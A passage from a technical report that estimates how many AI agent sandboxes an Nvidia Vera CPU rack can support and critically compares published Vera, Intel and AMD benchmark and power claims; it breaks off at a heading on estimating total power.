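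Fully suspending idle sandboxes can let a server hold far more of them. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the head of the software company Unikraft woke virtual machine number 1,000,000 on a single ordinary server, and it responded in about ten milliseconds. Nearly all of the server's virtual machines must have been asleep. When a supplier quotes a number of sandboxes per server, the buyer should ask how many can run commands at the same time.

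### When many sandboxes are busy at once

The margin of three standard deviations depends on sandboxes becoming busy at unrelated times. Reinforcement learning breaks that assumption at the start of every batch, when the sandboxes all go through setup together. At DeepSeek, a typical container job creates thousands of sandboxes, and the largest jobs request up to 32,000 within a short time. If the 264 sandboxes on one processor each need a core, three share each core and setup takes three times as long.

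Simultaneous installations can be worse. If Modal's tenfold spike applies to sandboxes that average a quarter of a core, each would use 2.5 cores while installing. Ten installations at once would then use up the processor's 22 spare cores. If all 264 sandboxes installed software together, they would need 660 cores, and the processor has only 88. Operators can avoid most of this by building packages into the image or by starting the sandboxes in groups. If neither is possible, one sandbox per core is a more sensible basis for RL estimates than the average duty cycle.

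Slow starts can also hold up the GPUs. *RollArt* (2025), a study of RL training for agents, found that when environments timed out, preparing them took 78% of the time that the model spent attempting tasks. The task-attempt phase took up to 21% longer when attempts had to wait for a whole group of environments at every step instead of continuing independently.

Commands that use many cores make shortages more likely, even when they start independently. If average demand stays at 66 cores but each burst uses eight cores and bursts are one-eighth as frequent, the standard deviation rises from 7 cores to about 23. The 22 spare cores then cover only about one standard deviation, and the processor runs short of cores about an eighth of the time. Large compilations and parallel test suites produce bursts like these. The operator can cap the cores per sandbox, which slows those commands, or set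 a lower target utilization and buy more processors.

Raj and colleagues doubled the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 64 to 128 on machines with 64 and 72 cores. The machines completed only 15–18% more work per second, and the average command took 1.5 times as long on the Intel processor and 1.9 times as long on Grace. The researchers recommend running no more than one or two CPU-heavy tasks per core and making the others wait. For a Vera processor, this would mean a limit of 88 to 176 active tasks, however many idle sandboxes it also holds.

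*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for individual commands. It sits between the agent and the model and holds back any response containing a command until the server has enough free capacity. The delay looks like a slightly slower model to the agent. The system predicts each command's CPU use from the highest peak among the sandbox's last three commands, and it moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as reserving each sandbox's full allocation did, with command times close to those on an uncrowded machine.

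Command times matter most when agents measure the speed of software. If an agent tests a program written for ten cores and the sandbox gets only six, the program appears slower than it is, and the agent may discard a good change. Li and colleagues' system brought scores on AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents try to make programs faster, 19 times closer to those from fully reserved machines than ordinary overcommitment did. An operator without such software should give performance-testing agents dedicated cores.

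Agents with strict time limits also need protection from other work on the same server. Huang and colleagues ran a chess program alongside background work that used half of a server's capacity, and each move took 45% longer. Giving the chess program priority barely helped, because background tasks still ran on the second thread of the same core. When the researchers also kept unrelated work off that thread, the slowdown fell to 17%. Vera's divided threads might reduce the interference, but shared caches and memory bandwidth would still cause some.

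Some operators avoid overcommitment. *CUA-Universe* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer through its desktop, and it gives each one a virtual machine with four virtual cores and 4 GB of memory, so a 128-core server holds 32 of them. Collecting 10,000 attempts of about five minutes each should have taken 26 hours on one server, but it took about 31 to 36 hours. With four full cores per desktop, a Vera rack would hold 5,632 desktops. Desktop programs keep running between an agent's actions, so their idle cores are harder to share with other sandboxes than a command-line agent's. But a short measurement might still show that two cores per desktop are enough.

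### Starting thousands of sandboxes at once

A rack that can hold 50,000 sandboxes also needs software that can start them fast enough. If sandboxes last 17 minutes on average, keeping 50,000 running means starting about 50 per second. One unit of DSec starts an average of 35 sandboxes per second, or about three million a day, but has exceeded 5,000 per second during bursts.

At DeepSeek's peak rate, an operator could create 50,000 sandboxes in ten seconds, but filling them with files takes longer. Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers on ten servers. The whole job took over 60 minutes when each server downloaded and unpacked complete images first. Loading files on demand cut this to about 35 minutes, about the same as when every image was already on the server. It also reduced the data that each server wrote to disk from over 1,600 GB to about 700 GB. On-demand loading still relied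 on local disks for everything the sandboxes wrote, so the question of drives in the Vera trays matters here too.

The scheduler, which chooses a server for each sandbox, can become another bottleneck. *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*, by Modal engineers Weld and Adams, explains why Modal replaced its scheduler. InfoQ covered the work in *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (September 2026). Kubernetes normally places containers one at a time and records every change in a central database. Each server also writes to the database regularly to show that it is still working. With tens of thousands of servers and a rush of new sandboxes, the database and the scheduler fall behind. Modal's old system had a similar central database.

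In Modal's new system, many scheduling servers work in parallel. Each keeps a recent copy of the state of all the machines in memory, picks a machine and sends it a request to start the sandbox. The machine accepts the request if it has room and rejects it otherwise. Because the copies may be slightly out of date, some requests go to machines without room, and the scheduling server then has to try again. Modal created a million sandboxes in under a minute this way, and half of them could run code within half a second of the request. DSec uses much the same approach: it samples a few servers and sends the request to the least busy one, which accepts or rejects it.

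A single Vera rack has only 128 servers, so its owner is unlikely to hit the limits that come from managing tens of thousands of machines. Weld and Adams also found a more relevant problem. When many containers started at once on one machine, they all waited for the same Linux kernel lock while setting up their network connections, and some took tens of seconds to start. Each Vera server would receive about 390 sandboxes if the rack filled with 50,000. A buyer should test starting that many at once on one server before relying on the rack for RL.

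ComputeSDK's *Scale Invitational 2026* (2026) was a public test of whether commercial services could hold 100,000 sandboxes at once. ComputeSDK, which makes software for using different sandbox services through one interface, scheduled the test for June 19, 2026, with six participants: Modal, E2B, Declaw, Northflank, Tensorlake and Isorun. Its founder, Snelling (2026), wrote in *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far* that the first version was fundamentally flawed because it deleted each sandbox right after creating it, so it measured how fast a service could create sandboxes but not how many it could keep alive. The final version used 1,000 machines to send the requests, kept all the sandboxes running together and checked each one again before shutting it down.

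All six services succeeded. According to ComputeSDK's *Sandbox milestones*, Modal took a median of 267 milliseconds to create a sandbox and another 1.24 seconds to run a first command in it. ComputeSDK recorded a median of 321 milliseconds for the first command at E2B and 17 milliseconds at Isorun. Tensorlake's *Run sandbox in your own cloud* reports that Tensorlake went from no sandboxes to 100,000 in 35 seconds.

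ComputeSDK warns that the only undistorted result is that every service held 100,000 sandboxes, so these times are a weak basis for ranking the services. The test shows that several companies have scheduling software good enough for a few Vera racks. It does not show how many working agents a server can support, because each sandbox only had to run one command that printed a program's version number.

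*Behind the scenes of Modal Sandboxes*, by the investor Amplify Partners, mentions a major AI lab that already runs about 100,000 sandboxes at once for RL and wants to reach a million. At 50,000 sandboxes per rack, that lab would need two Vera racks now and 20 to reach its goal. At one sandbox per core, it would need five now and 45 to reach its goal.

### How many CPU racks for each GPU rack

The sizing formula gives the number of agents a CPU rack can hold. To match CPU racks to GPU racks, an operator also needs to know how many agents a GPU rack keeps active. A GPU rack keeps more agents active than the number of conversations it generates text for at once, because some agents are running commands at any given moment. If agents spend 60% of their time using the model, a GPU rack that generates text for 7,200 conversations at once can support 7,200 ÷ 0.6 = 12,000 agents.

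With a duty cycle of 25% and a target utilization of 75%, those agents need 12,000 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 4,000 cores. At 4 GB each, they also need 48 TB of memory. These are 18% of a Vera rack's cores and 24% of its recommended memory, so one CPU rack could serve about four GPU racks.

The ratio is sensitive to the workload. If the agents spend only 30% of their time on the model and 60% running commands, the same GPU rack supports 24,000 agents, which need 19,200 cores, or 85% of a CPU rack. The figure of 7,200 conversations, or 100 per GPU, is an assumption, and the real number depends on the model, conversation length and the speed users expect.

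When all RL attempts start together, the operator provides enough cores to set up the whole batch at once. Overlapping attempts need more careful balancing. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a training system for agents that use tools, found that CPU and memory limit the preparation of environments, while the GPU limits the attempts themselves. It therefore assigns at least twice as many workers to running attempts as to preparing environments, which keeps the GPU busy without filling memory with sandboxes waiting to be used.

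Published systems offer a rough check, although none used Rubin GPUs. *ARL-Tangram* (2026) describes an RL cluster with separate CPU servers for coding tasks and other work. *VenusRL* (2026) lists the processors inside its GPU servers, a layout closer to that of an NVL72. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) and *CUA-Gym* (2026) cover training agents to use desktop computers, and report the number of virtual machines instead of cores.

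| System | GPUs | CPU resources | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARL-Tangram* | 40 | 3,840 cores in separate servers | 96 cores |
| Raj and colleagues | 1 | 64 or 72 cores | 64 or 72 cores |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3,168 cores in the same rack | 44 cores |
| *VenusRL* | 8 per server | 180 cores in the same server | 22.5 cores |
| *CUA-Gym*, smaller model | 192 | 2,000 virtual machines | about 10 machines |
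| *Qwen-CUA* | 512 | up to 2,000 virtual machines | about 4 machines |

Pairing one Vera CPU rack with one NVL72 would add 313 cores per GPU, over three times the highest ratio in the table. One CPU rack would cover about three NVL72 racks at *ARL-Tangram*'s ratio of 96 cores per GPU. The desktop agents need even fewer cores per GPU. *Qwen-CUA* would have used about 16 if each virtual machine had four cores, as in *CUA-Universe*.

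These ratios are probably too low for Rubin, because a faster GPU can keep more agents active. If one Rubin GPU did the work of three GPUs in the *ARL-Tangram* cluster, the same workload would need 288 cores per Rubin GPU, or about one CPU rack for each NVL72. A buyer could start with one CPU rack for every three or four GPU racks, measure how often agents wait for processor time, and leave space for more CPU racks.

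Sandboxes also make up a larger share of spending when models are cheaper. Li and colleagues calculated the total cost of running agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the benchmark that Anthropic used. CPU and memory made up 16% of the total with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 34% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% with GPT-6 Luna.

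## Judging the performance claims

The sizing estimates account for the number of Vera's cores but not their speed. A faster core finishes each command sooner, so it can serve more sandboxes. Suppose a sandbox has a duty cycle of 25% on an operator's current processors, and Vera runs its commands 1.5 times as fast. The waits between commands stay the same, so the duty cycle falls to about 18%. The rack's cores could then support about 93,000 sandboxes instead of 67,584, if it had enough memory for them.

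Nvidia says Vera delivers up to 1.8 times the performance of x86 processors. In tests that imitate agent work, the figure ranges from 1.2 to a little over 2 times, and in some scientific programs Vera is slower than its rivals. Much of the variation depends on which rival chip the tester chooses and whether they measure performance per core, per processor or per watt.

### Nvidia's claims and the chips behind them

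In March 2026, Nvidia claimed up to 1.5 times the sandbox performance of "competitive x86 platforms" and twice the performance per watt at rack level. By June it had raised the first figure, claiming in its datasheet up to 1.8 times the speed of "leading x86 CPUs". The datasheet's chart shows 1.7 times for both compilation and code analysis, and 1.9 times for Python. The Python result exceeds the "up to" figure probably because 1.8 is an average of the three results, which comes to just under 1.8.

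The chart labels its baseline only "x86 CPU". Nvidia does not give that CPU's model or number of cores, or the compiler and power setting used for either chip. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether the claim grew between March and June because Vera got faster or because Nvidia changed the comparison.

Nvidia is more specific about data analytics, graph processing and data preparation, where it names the rivals as AMD's EPYC Turin and Intel's Xeon 6 Granite Rapids, two processor families from 2024. Nvidia's July white paper also included results from SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of processor tests. Tom's Hardware reports that the rival in those tests was the EPYC 9755, a 128-core Turin chip. The results are unofficial, so SPEC has not reviewed them as it does published scores.

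The newest claim comes from *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026), a November 5 post on Nvidia's blog that compares data centers limited to 100 megawatts of power. According to the post, Vera supports 1.6 times more agents per watt than the fastest x86 processor and runs agents twice as fast as the most energy-efficient one. The post doesn't name either x86 processor.

Each of those two figures compares Vera with a rival on a quality the rival is not known for. Efficient chips with many cores usually have slower cores than chips built for speed, which use more energy for the same work. A harder test would compare Vera's speed with that of the fastest chip, and its agents per watt with those of the most efficient one. For these comparisons, Coutand offers only the phrases "industry-leading" and "leading energy efficiency". The post also leaves out what the agents were doing,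 how quickly they had to respond and whether the 100 megawatts included cooling.

### Per core, per processor and per watt

DeepInfra, a company that tested Vera for its own agents, and AInauten, a German AI news site, both treat Nvidia's 1.8 figure as a claim about individual cores. A faster core finishes a single command sooner, but the number of commands a processor can finish in an hour also depends on how many cores it has.

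The table converts Nvidia's two figures into throughput per processor, on the assumption that both apply to each core. A value above 1 means one Vera processor does more work than one x86 processor.

| Cores in the x86 processor | Vera's throughput if each core is 1.5 times as fast | If each core is 1.8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.06 | 2.48 |
| 128 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| 192 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
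| 256 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The calculation slightly understates Vera's relative performance in the lower rows. Manufacturers fit 192 or 256 cores into a processor partly by running each one more slowly, so Vera's lead per core should be larger there. Even so, a processor truthfully advertised as having cores that are 80% faster can still do less total work than a rival with twice as many cores, provided the operator has enough sandboxes to keep all of them busy.

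The best unit for comparing performance depends on what is scarce. For a user waiting on a coding agent, the speed of one core matters most. If software is licensed per processor, performance per processor is the natural measure. An operator whose data center has no spare electricity should compare work per watt, measured at the wall socket and including memory, fans and network equipment. Per-rack figures need particular care because a rack can be full when it runs out of space, power or cooling.

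### Modal's test under load

Modal, a sandbox provider, published the test that most resembles the work of a busy sandbox server. Its engineers ran the reference solutions for 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, each followed by the program that checks the result. No AI model takes part, so Modal calls the test the Agentless Agent Bench, according to Killian (2026), in *Modal Claims NVIDIA Vera CPUs Offer 2X Throughput Over Intel And AMD*. The tasks include compilation, file searches, version control with Git, and device emulation.

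Modal started the containers in advance and removed all network calls so that the test measured only the processor and its memory. It then ran more and more tasks in parallel and counted how many each machine completed and verified in a fixed period. Vera completed up to twice as many tasks as an equivalent Intel Granite Rapids system. Individual tasks took about as long on Vera as on the Intel system, and sometimes less.

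EconoTimes' *Modal Plans Nvidia Vera CPUs for AI Sandboxes After Throughput Tests* (2026) reports that Vera's advantage was smaller and inconsistent when Modal ran one task at a time on an otherwise idle machine. This fits how server processors behave, because a single task on an idle chip has the shared cache and memory to itself, and x86 processors also raise their clock speed when few cores are busy. Those benefits disappear as the chip fills up. Vera has about twice as much memory bandwidth to divide among its cores, and each core keeps its two threads more separate.

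An operator whose servers are lightly loaded, or run only one agent each, should therefore expect less than Modal's headline figure.

Coutand's summary of the test reports up to twice the throughput per core, while Killian and EconoTimes apply the figure to whole systems. The two claims are equivalent if the Intel and Vera machines had the same number of cores. Against a 128-core Intel processor, however, twice the throughput per core would be only about 1.4 times the throughput per processor. Tom's Hardware's *Modal taps Nvidia Vera CPUs after firm's internal tests show 2x throughput*, which draws on a Reuters report, extends the result to Modal's AMD processors. The detailed descriptions of the benchmark name only Intel's Granite Rapids, so it is safer to treat the result as a comparison with Intel.

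Modal had received its first Vera server only the week before it published these results, according to EconoTimes. They are early results from one machine, and later software changes could improve or worsen them.

### DeepInfra's replay of production agents

DeepInfra, which hosts AI models and runs agents for customers, compared Vera with three families of x86 processors. *We Benchmarked NVIDIA Vera, the CPU for Agents* (July 2026) describes how the company recorded traffic from one of its own agents and replayed it at a fixed pace. No model generated text during a run, so random differences in model output could not affect the result. Each turn of the agent included fixed amounts of three kinds of work: orchestration code with many branches, launching sandboxed code, and data processing that depends on memory bandwidth.

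DeepInfra limited every chip to 20 physical cores with one thread each and discarded any run that used more. It tested ordinary containers and Kata microVMs, which are small virtual machines that isolate each agent more strongly. In production, DeepInfra uses these microVMs to run untrusted code. The table shows how long one orchestration step took.

| Processor | Ordinary containers | Small virtual machines |
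|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 29 ms | 58 ms |
| AMD Turin (Zen 5 cores) | 35 ms | 87 ms |
| Intel Granite Rapids | 51 ms | 103 ms |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 64 ms | 122 ms |

DeepInfra's headline figure of 2.2 times compares Vera with Sapphire Rapids, which Intel launched in 2023. Vera's advantage in ordinary containers is 1.76 times against Granite Rapids and 1.2 times against AMD's processor. On Nvidia's blog, Coutand nevertheless describes the result as up to 2.2 times the speed of "the best x86 processor", but the best x86 processor in DeepInfra's own test was AMD's.

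In virtual machines, Vera's lead over AMD grows to 1.5 times. DeepInfra found that virtual machines made typical work 1.5 to 2 times slower on every chip and launching new processes roughly 5 to 13.5 times slower, with a penalty about half as large on Arm as on x86. A step takes longer in a virtual machine on Vera than in an ordinary container on Granite Rapids, so an operator who changes both the processor and the sandbox type could misread the result.

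DeepInfra also measured how many agents 20 cores could serve with no errors and 99% of responses arriving within six seconds. In virtual machines, Vera handled 256 agents at once. The x86 chips handled 160, although Granite Rapids' best result was 192. That is 12.8 agents per core for Vera and 8 to 9.6 for the others.

Equal partitions are a fair way to compare cores, but they don't reflect the higher core counts of rival processors. If all cores performed as they did in the test, a whole Vera would hold 1,126 agents, a 128-core AMD chip 1,024 and a 192-core one 1,536. The last number is probably too high because AMD's 192-core processor uses a denser, slower version of the core.

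DeepInfra tested a full Vera processor, which ran at least 574 agents within the limit, about half as many as you would expect from the 20-core result. The processor still had spare capacity, but the software that starts the virtual machines had become the bottleneck.

Using both threads of each core raised throughput by 20.5% at high load, mostly because the second thread handled the overhead of virtualization. One of DeepInfra's own Granite Rapids servers was slower at agent work than the rented server with the same chip, because the company had capped the processor's clock at about 2.55 GHz to make it more predictable at running models. A buyer who compares a new Vera server with an old x86 server should check for settings like this before attributing the difference to the chip.

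### Daytona, Perplexity and Prime Intellect

Daytona, another company that provides sandboxes for agents, ran up to 2,000 sandboxes on one Vera processor, or almost 23 per core. According to Coutand, it started 1,000 sandboxes in 10.8 seconds and completed 12.7 jobs per second with 2,000 running. Coutand follows these two figures with "versus 88.4 seconds with x86", which can only be compared with the 10.8 seconds. On that reading, Vera started the sandboxes about eight times as fast. The post does not name the x86 processor or say how many jobs it completed per second.

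Faster cores alone are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap, since the largest differences in DeepInfra's step times were about twofold. Starting a sandbox also involves storage, networking and locks in the operating system, and any of these could have differed between the two machines.

The job rate of 12.7 per second is easier to interpret. If all 2,000 sandboxes had work the whole time, the average job took about 157 seconds from start to finish. With 88 cores, the average job can have used at most about seven seconds of processor time. Daytona's sandboxes were therefore either doing light work or waiting for a core much of the time. Memory would also be tight, because 2,000 sandboxes on a processor with Nvidia's recommended memory would have about 0.39 GB each.

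The search company Perplexity ran agentic coding tasks 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on what Coutand calls "traditional CPUs". AInauten adds that Perplexity's sandboxes launched up to 1.9 times as fast. Neither account specifies which processor Vera was compared with or how busy the machines were.

Prime Intellect, which trains models with reinforcement learning, reported 30% more sandbox throughput per processor from Vera than from x86 alternatives, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results*. This smaller gain may be consistent with Modal's doubling. If Prime Intellect's x86 processor had 128 cores, 30% more throughput per processor would mean that each Vera core did 1.9 times as much work.

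All these companies either sell sandboxes or use them heavily, so they understand the workload. They are also Nvidia's customers or early users, and Nvidia selected which of their results to publicize. DeepInfra chose its main comparison before it measured Vera, which left less room for choices that favor Vera.

### Scripted tasks and live agents

Modal and DeepInfra had good reason to keep the model out of their tests. Zheng and colleagues found that a live agent's time on the same task varies widely, so a tester would need many runs to detect a processor that is 20% faster.

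Scripted tests overstate the benefit to a user because Vera can shorten only the part of a task that runs on the processor. Raj and colleagues found that a coding agent spent 25% to 65% of its time running commands. If Vera runs those commands 1.8 times as fast, a task finishes 11% sooner at the low end of that range and 29% sooner at the high end.

If Perplexity's 1.5-times speedup covers whole tasks, including the model's share, the same arithmetic implies that the commands, which ran 1.8 times as fast, accounted for 75% of the original time. That is possible for an agent that mostly compiles and tests, but it seems more likely that Perplexity timed only the processor's part of the work.

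Tests with reference solutions also miss the mistakes a live agent makes, such as installing packages it does not need, running the same tests repeatedly and sometimes starting a search of the entire file system. These mistakes add bursts of disk and network activity that Modal's test excluded by design. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center* notes that no standard benchmark yet measures the processor's part in a complete agent task.

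### Phoronix's tests at Nvidia's headquarters

*NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks* (Larabel, 2026), published in May on the Linux hardware site Phoronix, gave the first public benchmark results for the chip. Larabel ran the tests at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, at the company's invitation. The programs included compilers, Python, Java, databases, file compression and video encoding.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera CPU With 88 Olympus "Arm" Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* reports that Vera was on average 10% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F, a 64-core Turin chip built for high clock speeds. Its average lead was 55% over Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, from the Granite Rapids family, and 63% over Grace.

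Vera's 10% lead over the AMD chip is less impressive per core, because Vera has 88 cores to AMD's 64. If every program had used all the cores, each AMD core would have been about 25% faster than a Vera core. Many programs in a collection like this use only some of the cores, so that estimate understates Vera's speed per core. Still, the result does not fit Nvidia's claim of a general 80% lead per core over "leading" x86 processors. That figure fits the Intel chip much better.

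PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike* points out that Nvidia dictated the kinds of workload Larabel could test. This is a serious weakness for someone choosing a general-purpose server, but it matters less to a buyer of sandboxes, because the permitted workloads included compilation and Python, which coding agents run. Nvidia could still have left out programs in those categories that run badly on Vera.

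In October, Phoronix tested a server with two Vera processors on scientific software, including the fluid dynamics program OpenFOAM and the weather model WRF. Vera performed better overall than servers with two EPYC 9575F, two EPYC 9755 or two Xeon 6980P processors, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026). Two of the three rival servers had 256 cores, compared with 176 in the Vera server. The test programs move large amounts of data through memory, where Vera is strongest, so the result is weak evidence of how well Vera would run an agent that edits and compiles code.

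### The Bristol measurements

The most detailed outside study, *NVIDIA Vera* (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026), comes from the University of Bristol. The researchers tested an engineering sample of Vera supplied by Nvidia against Grace and two 96-core processors rented from Amazon's cloud, AMD's EPYC 9R45 (Turin) and Intel's Xeon 6975P-C (Granite Rapids). They chose the AMD and Intel chips partly because their core counts are close to Vera's, and they note that both companies sell chips with more cores. They used the same compiler on all four machines.

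Memory bandwidth was Vera's clearest win. With every core reading and writing, Vera sustained 1,088 GB/s, or 88.6% of its theoretical peak, compared with 553 GB/s for the Intel chip and 332 GB/s for the AMD chip. Per core, that is 12.4 GB/s for Vera, 5.8 for Intel and 3.5 for AMD. Nvidia's claim of three times the bandwidth per core holds against the AMD chip, but Vera has only 2.1 times the Intel chip's bandwidth per core. In its own tests of October 30, Tom's Hardware also found that Vera had the highest memory bandwidth and the best Python performance of the chips it compared.

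Moore and colleagues also measured how long a core waits for data. Vera had the shortest waits when the data fit within about 128 MB. Part of this advantage came from hardware that records a sequence of memory addresses and fetches the data early when the sequence repeats, as it did in the test. A program that never repeats a sequence would benefit less. With more than 512 MB of data, Vera's waits were the longest of the four.

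Passing data between cores took at most 77 nanoseconds on Vera. On the AMD chip it took about 27 nanoseconds within a group of eight cores but 130 to 244 between groups. This supports Nvidia's argument that developers do not need to account for which Vera core their software runs on. For sandboxes the benefit is mostly indirect, since separate agents seldom share data.

Across six scientific applications, Vera averaged 1.89 times the speed of Grace and the Intel chip 1.72 times. That makes Vera only 10% faster than Intel overall, and the average conceals large differences:

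- In GROMACS, which simulates the movement of molecules, the Intel chip was 1.65 times as fast as Vera.
- In CASTEP, which calculates the properties of materials, Intel was about 1.6 times as fast and AMD about 1.1 times.
- In miniBUDE, a small program based on software for fitting drug molecules to proteins, AMD was 2.38 times as fast.
- In CG, a test that solves large systems of equations, AMD was 1.22 times as fast on the larger problem, though Vera won on a smaller one.

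The first three programs do a lot of arithmetic on numbers already in the processor. Vera's vector units handle 128 bits at a time, while AMD's handle 512, so Vera needs far more instructions for the same calculation. Less mature software also slowed Vera. Moore and colleagues ran CASTEP with general versions of the mathematical libraries it relies on, instead of versions tuned for each chip. In CG, Vera lost time translating memory addresses.

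Agents that write and test ordinary code rarely run anything like miniBUDE. The losses matter more for physical simulations, which Supermicro suggests as a use for the rack. A laboratory whose agents run GROMACS, for example, should test it on Vera before buying the rack, or keep running it on GPUs.

The study also found that running two threads per core instead of one raised application performance by 11% on average and nearly doubled the speed of Neutral, a particle simulation that spends most of its time waiting for memory. But in a test called FT, the second thread cut performance by 39% on the larger problem because the threads competed for cache. Dividing the data into smaller blocks recovered the loss. An operator cannot make that kind of change inside an agent's sandbox, so it is worth measuring real workloads with one thread per core and with two.

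### AMD's counterclaims

According to AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (June 2026), a 100-kilowatt rack of its 192-core EPYC 9965 processors does 2.37 times as much work as a 100-kilowatt rack of Vera processors. For AMD's next generation, the 256-core Venice, the figure is 3.3 times.

AMD's figures are estimates for racks that nobody built. To estimate Vera's performance, AMD took earlier results for Grace on six server workloads, such as web serving and databases, and multiplied each by 1.63, Vera's average lead over Grace in the Phoronix tests. AMD then estimated each server's power from the TDPs of its processors and calculated how many servers would fit within 100 kilowatts. In *AMD fires back at Nvidia*, Roach (2026) advised readers to pay attention to the footnotes.

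AMD's method is fragile. Its numbers imply that a server with two Xeon 6980P processors does about 1.7 times as much work as one with two Veras, yet Phoronix, the source of AMD's factor, found a single Vera to be 55% faster than a single Xeon 6980P. Both results could be roughly right for their own programs, because web servers and databases can use every core while many desktop-style benchmarks cannot. But then AMD should not have applied a factor from one kind of program to the other. Moore and colleagues found that Vera's lead over Grace ranged from 1.43 times in CASTEP to 2.76 times in a fluid simulation, so no single factor would suit six different workloads.

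AMD's September figures deserve more attention because they are benchmark results for Venice itself. According to TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026), the 256-core EPYC 9996 scored 2.24 times as high as Vera in SPECrate 2026, a test that runs many copies of a program at once. The EPYC has 2.9 times as many cores, so by AMD's measurement each Vera core did about 1.3 times as much work as each EPYC core.

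AMD's 96-core model is the closer rival for fast agents. Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia* reports AMD's claim that the chip is 20% faster per core than Vera. At that speed, and with eight more cores, it would do about 1.3 times as much work per processor as Vera.

These claims come from a competitor, just as the 1.8 figure comes from Nvidia, but they show how quickly the comparison can become outdated. Modal and DeepInfra tested Vera against Turin, Granite Rapids and older chips, whereas a buyer taking delivery in 2027 will be choosing between Vera and Venice. Moore and colleagues name Venice and Intel's forthcoming Diamond Rapids as the next processors to test.

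Each company's figures favor its own chip on power efficiency. AMD estimated in June that a Venice server would draw 1.41 times as much power as a Vera server. Dividing the September score by that estimate gives Venice 1.6 times as much work per watt as Vera. Nvidia claims that Vera runs 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the "fastest" x86 chip, but that chip may not have been Venice and is unlikely to have been a 256-core model. Settling the question would require measuring the power both servers draw while running the same sandboxes.

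### What the testers knew about power

None of these tests includes a published measurement of Vera's power draw. Moore and colleagues limited their sample to the equivalent of a 450-watt TDP, and Larabel gives the same peak rating for the chip he tested. NoobFeed's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks* calls the lack of power and efficiency data the main gap in the Phoronix results.

Even estimates of the memory's power use differ. Larabel puts it at about 50 watts or less, while Nvidia claims less than 30 watts, compared with more than 100 for ordinary DDR5. Across 256 processors, the difference between 30 and 50 watts would be about 5 kilowatts.

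Operators can set Vera's power anywhere from 250 to 450 watts, and the Phoronix and Bristol results are for the top of that range. At 250 watts the cores would have to run more slowly under full load, but probably by much less than the 44% reduction in power, because processors become less efficient near their maximum speed. Nvidia has not published sandbox results across this range. Buyers should ask for speed and efficiency measured at the same setting, because a claim could otherwise combine speed at 450 watts with efficiency at 250.

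### From one server to 256 processors

Nvidia claims on its product page that the rack completes workloads up to 80% faster than traditional CPU infrastructure. This is the datasheet's figure for a single processor, applied to 256 processors. Whether the full rack achieves the same speedup depends on what the sandboxes do.

Single-processor performance should carry over well to the rack for commands that stay inside one server, since load on one server should not slow down an agent's compiler on another. Going from one processor to two also seems to cause no problems for at least some software. Coutand reports that the database company ClickHouse ran its standard program on a two-processor Vera server, and performance rose almost in line with the number of cores, up to all 176.

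The effect of sharing power and cooling is easy to predict. If the site can supply the rack with full power and keep the chips within their temperature limits, each processor should run as fast as it did alone. The Bristol sample was air-cooled, so the rack's liquid cooling is unlikely to make its processors slower than that sample. If the operator sets a lower power limit to fit the building's supply, all 256 processors slow down together, and results from tests at 450 watts no longer apply.

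The network is harder to judge because the testers avoided it. Modal removed network calls and started its containers beforehand, and DeepInfra injected work of a fixed size. Loading files at Daytona's start rate could overload the network. One processor started about 93 sandboxes per second, which would be almost 24,000 per second for a full rack. If each sandbox has a 3.5 GB image and reads 4% to 13% of it, as in the measurements by Zheng, Huang and their colleagues, the rack would have to load between 3.3 and 10.8 TB of files every second.

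With 64 network cards, each with four 200-gigabit lanes, the rack could receive at most 6.4 TB per second, and few storage systems could deliver that much. Keeping a copy of the image on each server would reduce the traffic considerably when many sandboxes use the same one. Without those copies, the rack would not reach 256 times Daytona's rate on one processor.

Central software can also fail to keep up, as Modal's engineers found when they replaced their scheduler. DeepInfra hit a similar limit on one processor, where starting virtual machines held the total to about half of what the cores could have served. Adding processors would not remove such a limit if every server has it.

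Delays that are rare on one server become common across a rack. Suppose each server has a slow spell 1% of the time, perhaps because its disk is full or several compilations coincide. A tester with one server would hardly notice. In a rack of 128 servers, at least one would be in a slow spell 72% of the time. That server runs a small share of the agents, so total throughput barely changes. But if a reinforcement learning job spreads a batch across the rack and waits for every attempt to finish, the slow server can delay the entire update.

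Before accepting a rack, a buyer can test for most of this by comparing the number of tasks completed per processor on one server with the number on all 128, using the same mix of work and the power setting planned for the site. The tasks should include fetching images, installing packages and calling outside services, and they should run in the type of sandbox planned for production. If the number per processor falls as servers are added, the buyer can repeat the run with images already in place. If the number then recovers, storage or the network is probably the cause. Otherwise, the buyer can check clock speeds, coolant temperatures and the scheduler.

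## Planning power and cooling

A Vera processor's power setting determines how fast it runs and how much electricity and cooling the site has to supply. At 250 to 450 watts each, the rack's 256 processors draw between 64 and 115 kilowatts, almost all of which turns into heat. Across 22,500 sandboxes, the power draw works out to about 3 to 5 watts each.

The whole rack draws more power than its processors alone, because memory, network cards, switches and power converters also use electricity. Nvidia had not disclosed the rack's power draw when ServeTheHome described the rack, and it is still missing from Nvidia's specification table and Supermicro's web page. A buyer needs the maximum figure in writing from Supermicro, and can plan with an estimate until then.

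### Estimating the total

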